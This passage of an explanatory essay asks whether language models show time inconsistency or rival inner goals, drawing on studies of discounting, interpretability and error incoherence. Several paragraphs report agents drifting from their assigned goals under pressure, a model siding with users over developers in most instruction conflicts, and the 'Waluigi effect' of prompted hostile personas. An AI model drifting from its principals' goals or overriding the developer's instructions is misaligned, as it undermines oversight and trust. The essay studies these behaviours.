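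Hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain the later lapses, though they resemble broken plans, just as it doesn't explain why children give up partway. An average chance of about 0.7 percent per minute of answering "eat" would produce the same number of lapses. The character in the prompt mattered far more than the delay. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times higher for a child character than for an adult, and the model waited to the end in almost every run when the prompt gave neither an age nor a taste for sweets. Making the model question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 percent.

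Long tasks come closer to testing whether an AI keeps to a plan. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced one such test and found that every agent tended to drift further from its assigned goal in long tasks and under pressure to pursue something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes newer agents that had to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits. They resisted the pressure well, but often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already gone off course. This behaviour resembles losing sight of a plan more than giving in to temptation, because no reward was getting closer.

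### Would an AI pay to restrict itself?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model would give something up to limit its own later choices. The theory predicts that a sophisticated agent with k = 0.0016, choosing a year ahead between the 100 dollars and the 108, would pay up to about 1.15 dollars today to remove the option of taking the 100.

Acceptance alone would prove little, because language models are trained on text that includes the story of Odysseus and a great deal of advice about self-control. A model might therefore recommend commitment without predicting any reversal in its own choices. In the gym experiment, many people accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less, so researchers could also offer the model the opposite restriction and check whether it gives something up only for the one that blocks choices it later makes.

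### Looking for rival parts

Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for where it chooses between sooner and later rewards. They copied the activity of individual components from one run of the model into another and observed which copies changed the choice. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the stack of layers that process the text.

These layers first represent how far away the deadline is. In the few steps between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, the network turns this into a preference for one option. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 made long-term answers about 3.4 times more likely relative to short-term ones, and similar patterns could also shift answers toward the short term.

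The researchers found a region that carries time preference, but they didn't find a separate planner and doer in it. The same layers produced both patient and impatient choices, and they also carried unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. Brain scans by Glimcher and colleagues similarly found one value signal rather than two.

Conflicting instructions come closer to rival goals, as when a developer tells a model to do one thing and a user asks for the opposite. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10 percent of such conflicts. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity predicted with 97 percent accuracy which side it would follow, 17 percentage points better than a classifier using only general information about each case. Changing that activity made the model follow the developer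 in 53 percent of cases, up from 13 percent. The activity therefore carries a signal about how the model will resolve a conflict. But the conflict came from its instructions, so the signal doesn't show that the model had two goals of its own.

Models that write out their reasoning often seem to argue with themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that internal features associated with different personalities and kinds of expertise conflict more in these models than in ordinary ones. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents switched their preferred action an average of six times before settling on one, typically about halfway through their reasoning. Both findings are consistent with several parts competing for control, but also with one agent considering different ways to reach the same goal.

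Lee and colleagues predict that when developers strengthen a benevolent persona (a character the model can adopt) but keep the model's overall behaviour close enough to what it was, some opposing component must gain weight to make up the difference. They use this to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt the opposite behaviour. They also prove that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the good one alone. The proofs are about probabilities, so researchers would still have to find the two personas inside a trained model.

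Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method can reliably attribute even one goal to an AI agent. In an agent that moved across a grid towards a target, they found a rough internal map and plans several steps long that broadly matched its moves. A test for rival goals would have to find two such plans, with different targets, in the same model.

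### Inconsistent errors are not inner conflict

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They posed each question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its squared error of 9 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

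The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steadily reduces a quantity. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the aim sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

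Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, though they add that bias, or consistent error, could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. Their method needs a known right answer, and a choice between 60 dollars now and 100 later doesn't have one.

Variance in a model's answers doesn't show that the model contains competing parts. An agent with one goal would vary a lot if it pursued that goal unreliably, and two subagents that disagreed would produce no variance if they always settled on the same compromise. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as it would with random noise, but the result would be the same if subagents took turns at random.

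*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows another kind of inconsistency without temptation. In its experiments, 12 models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models almost never ranked options in a circle, so a money pump would rarely work on them. But changing the order of the options, or adding one that was worse in every way, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

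In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the cost of resisting temptation explains such effects. It doesn't explain this one, because an investment that is worse in every way tempts nobody. Buchanan and Foster also trained one AI model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices matched the target closely. At least for this narrow kind of choice, training can give a model a single ranking of options, chosen by its trainers.

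### Bundling and the model's own record

Bundling also has a clear test. Suppose the agent with k = 0.0016 chooses between 100 dollars and 108 dollars 60 days later, four times at 120-day intervals. In present value, waiting loses about 1.46 dollars on the first occasion, makes almost no difference on the second, and gains 0.72 and 1.14 dollars on the third and fourth. The total is positive, so the agent should wait if it had to settle all four choices at once, though it would take the 100 dollars if it faced only the first. Researchers could copy Kirby and Guastello's design, but no such experiment on language models seems to exist.

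Ainslie's theory suggests that bundling might come more easily to a language model than to a person. A person who waits today can only guess whether they will wait next time. A model with fixed weights that faces the same prompt again will probably answer the same way, so its present choice is very good evidence about its later ones. This would make bundling easier only if the model took that evidence into account when choosing.

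Models respond to their own past choices when they can see them. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured how much a model's answer to one question changes its answer to a related one. For example, a model might be asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open models, the effect depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, which was the same for every topic. In most of the models trained to follow instructions, the researchers could remove the effect with little loss of general ability.

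This mechanism lets an earlier choice influence a later one, as a resolution is supposed to. But Ainslie's smoker keeps a resolution because breaking it would put later rewards at risk, and these questions involved no rewards. The same mechanism could also make a lapse more likely to recur if the model reads a record of giving in.
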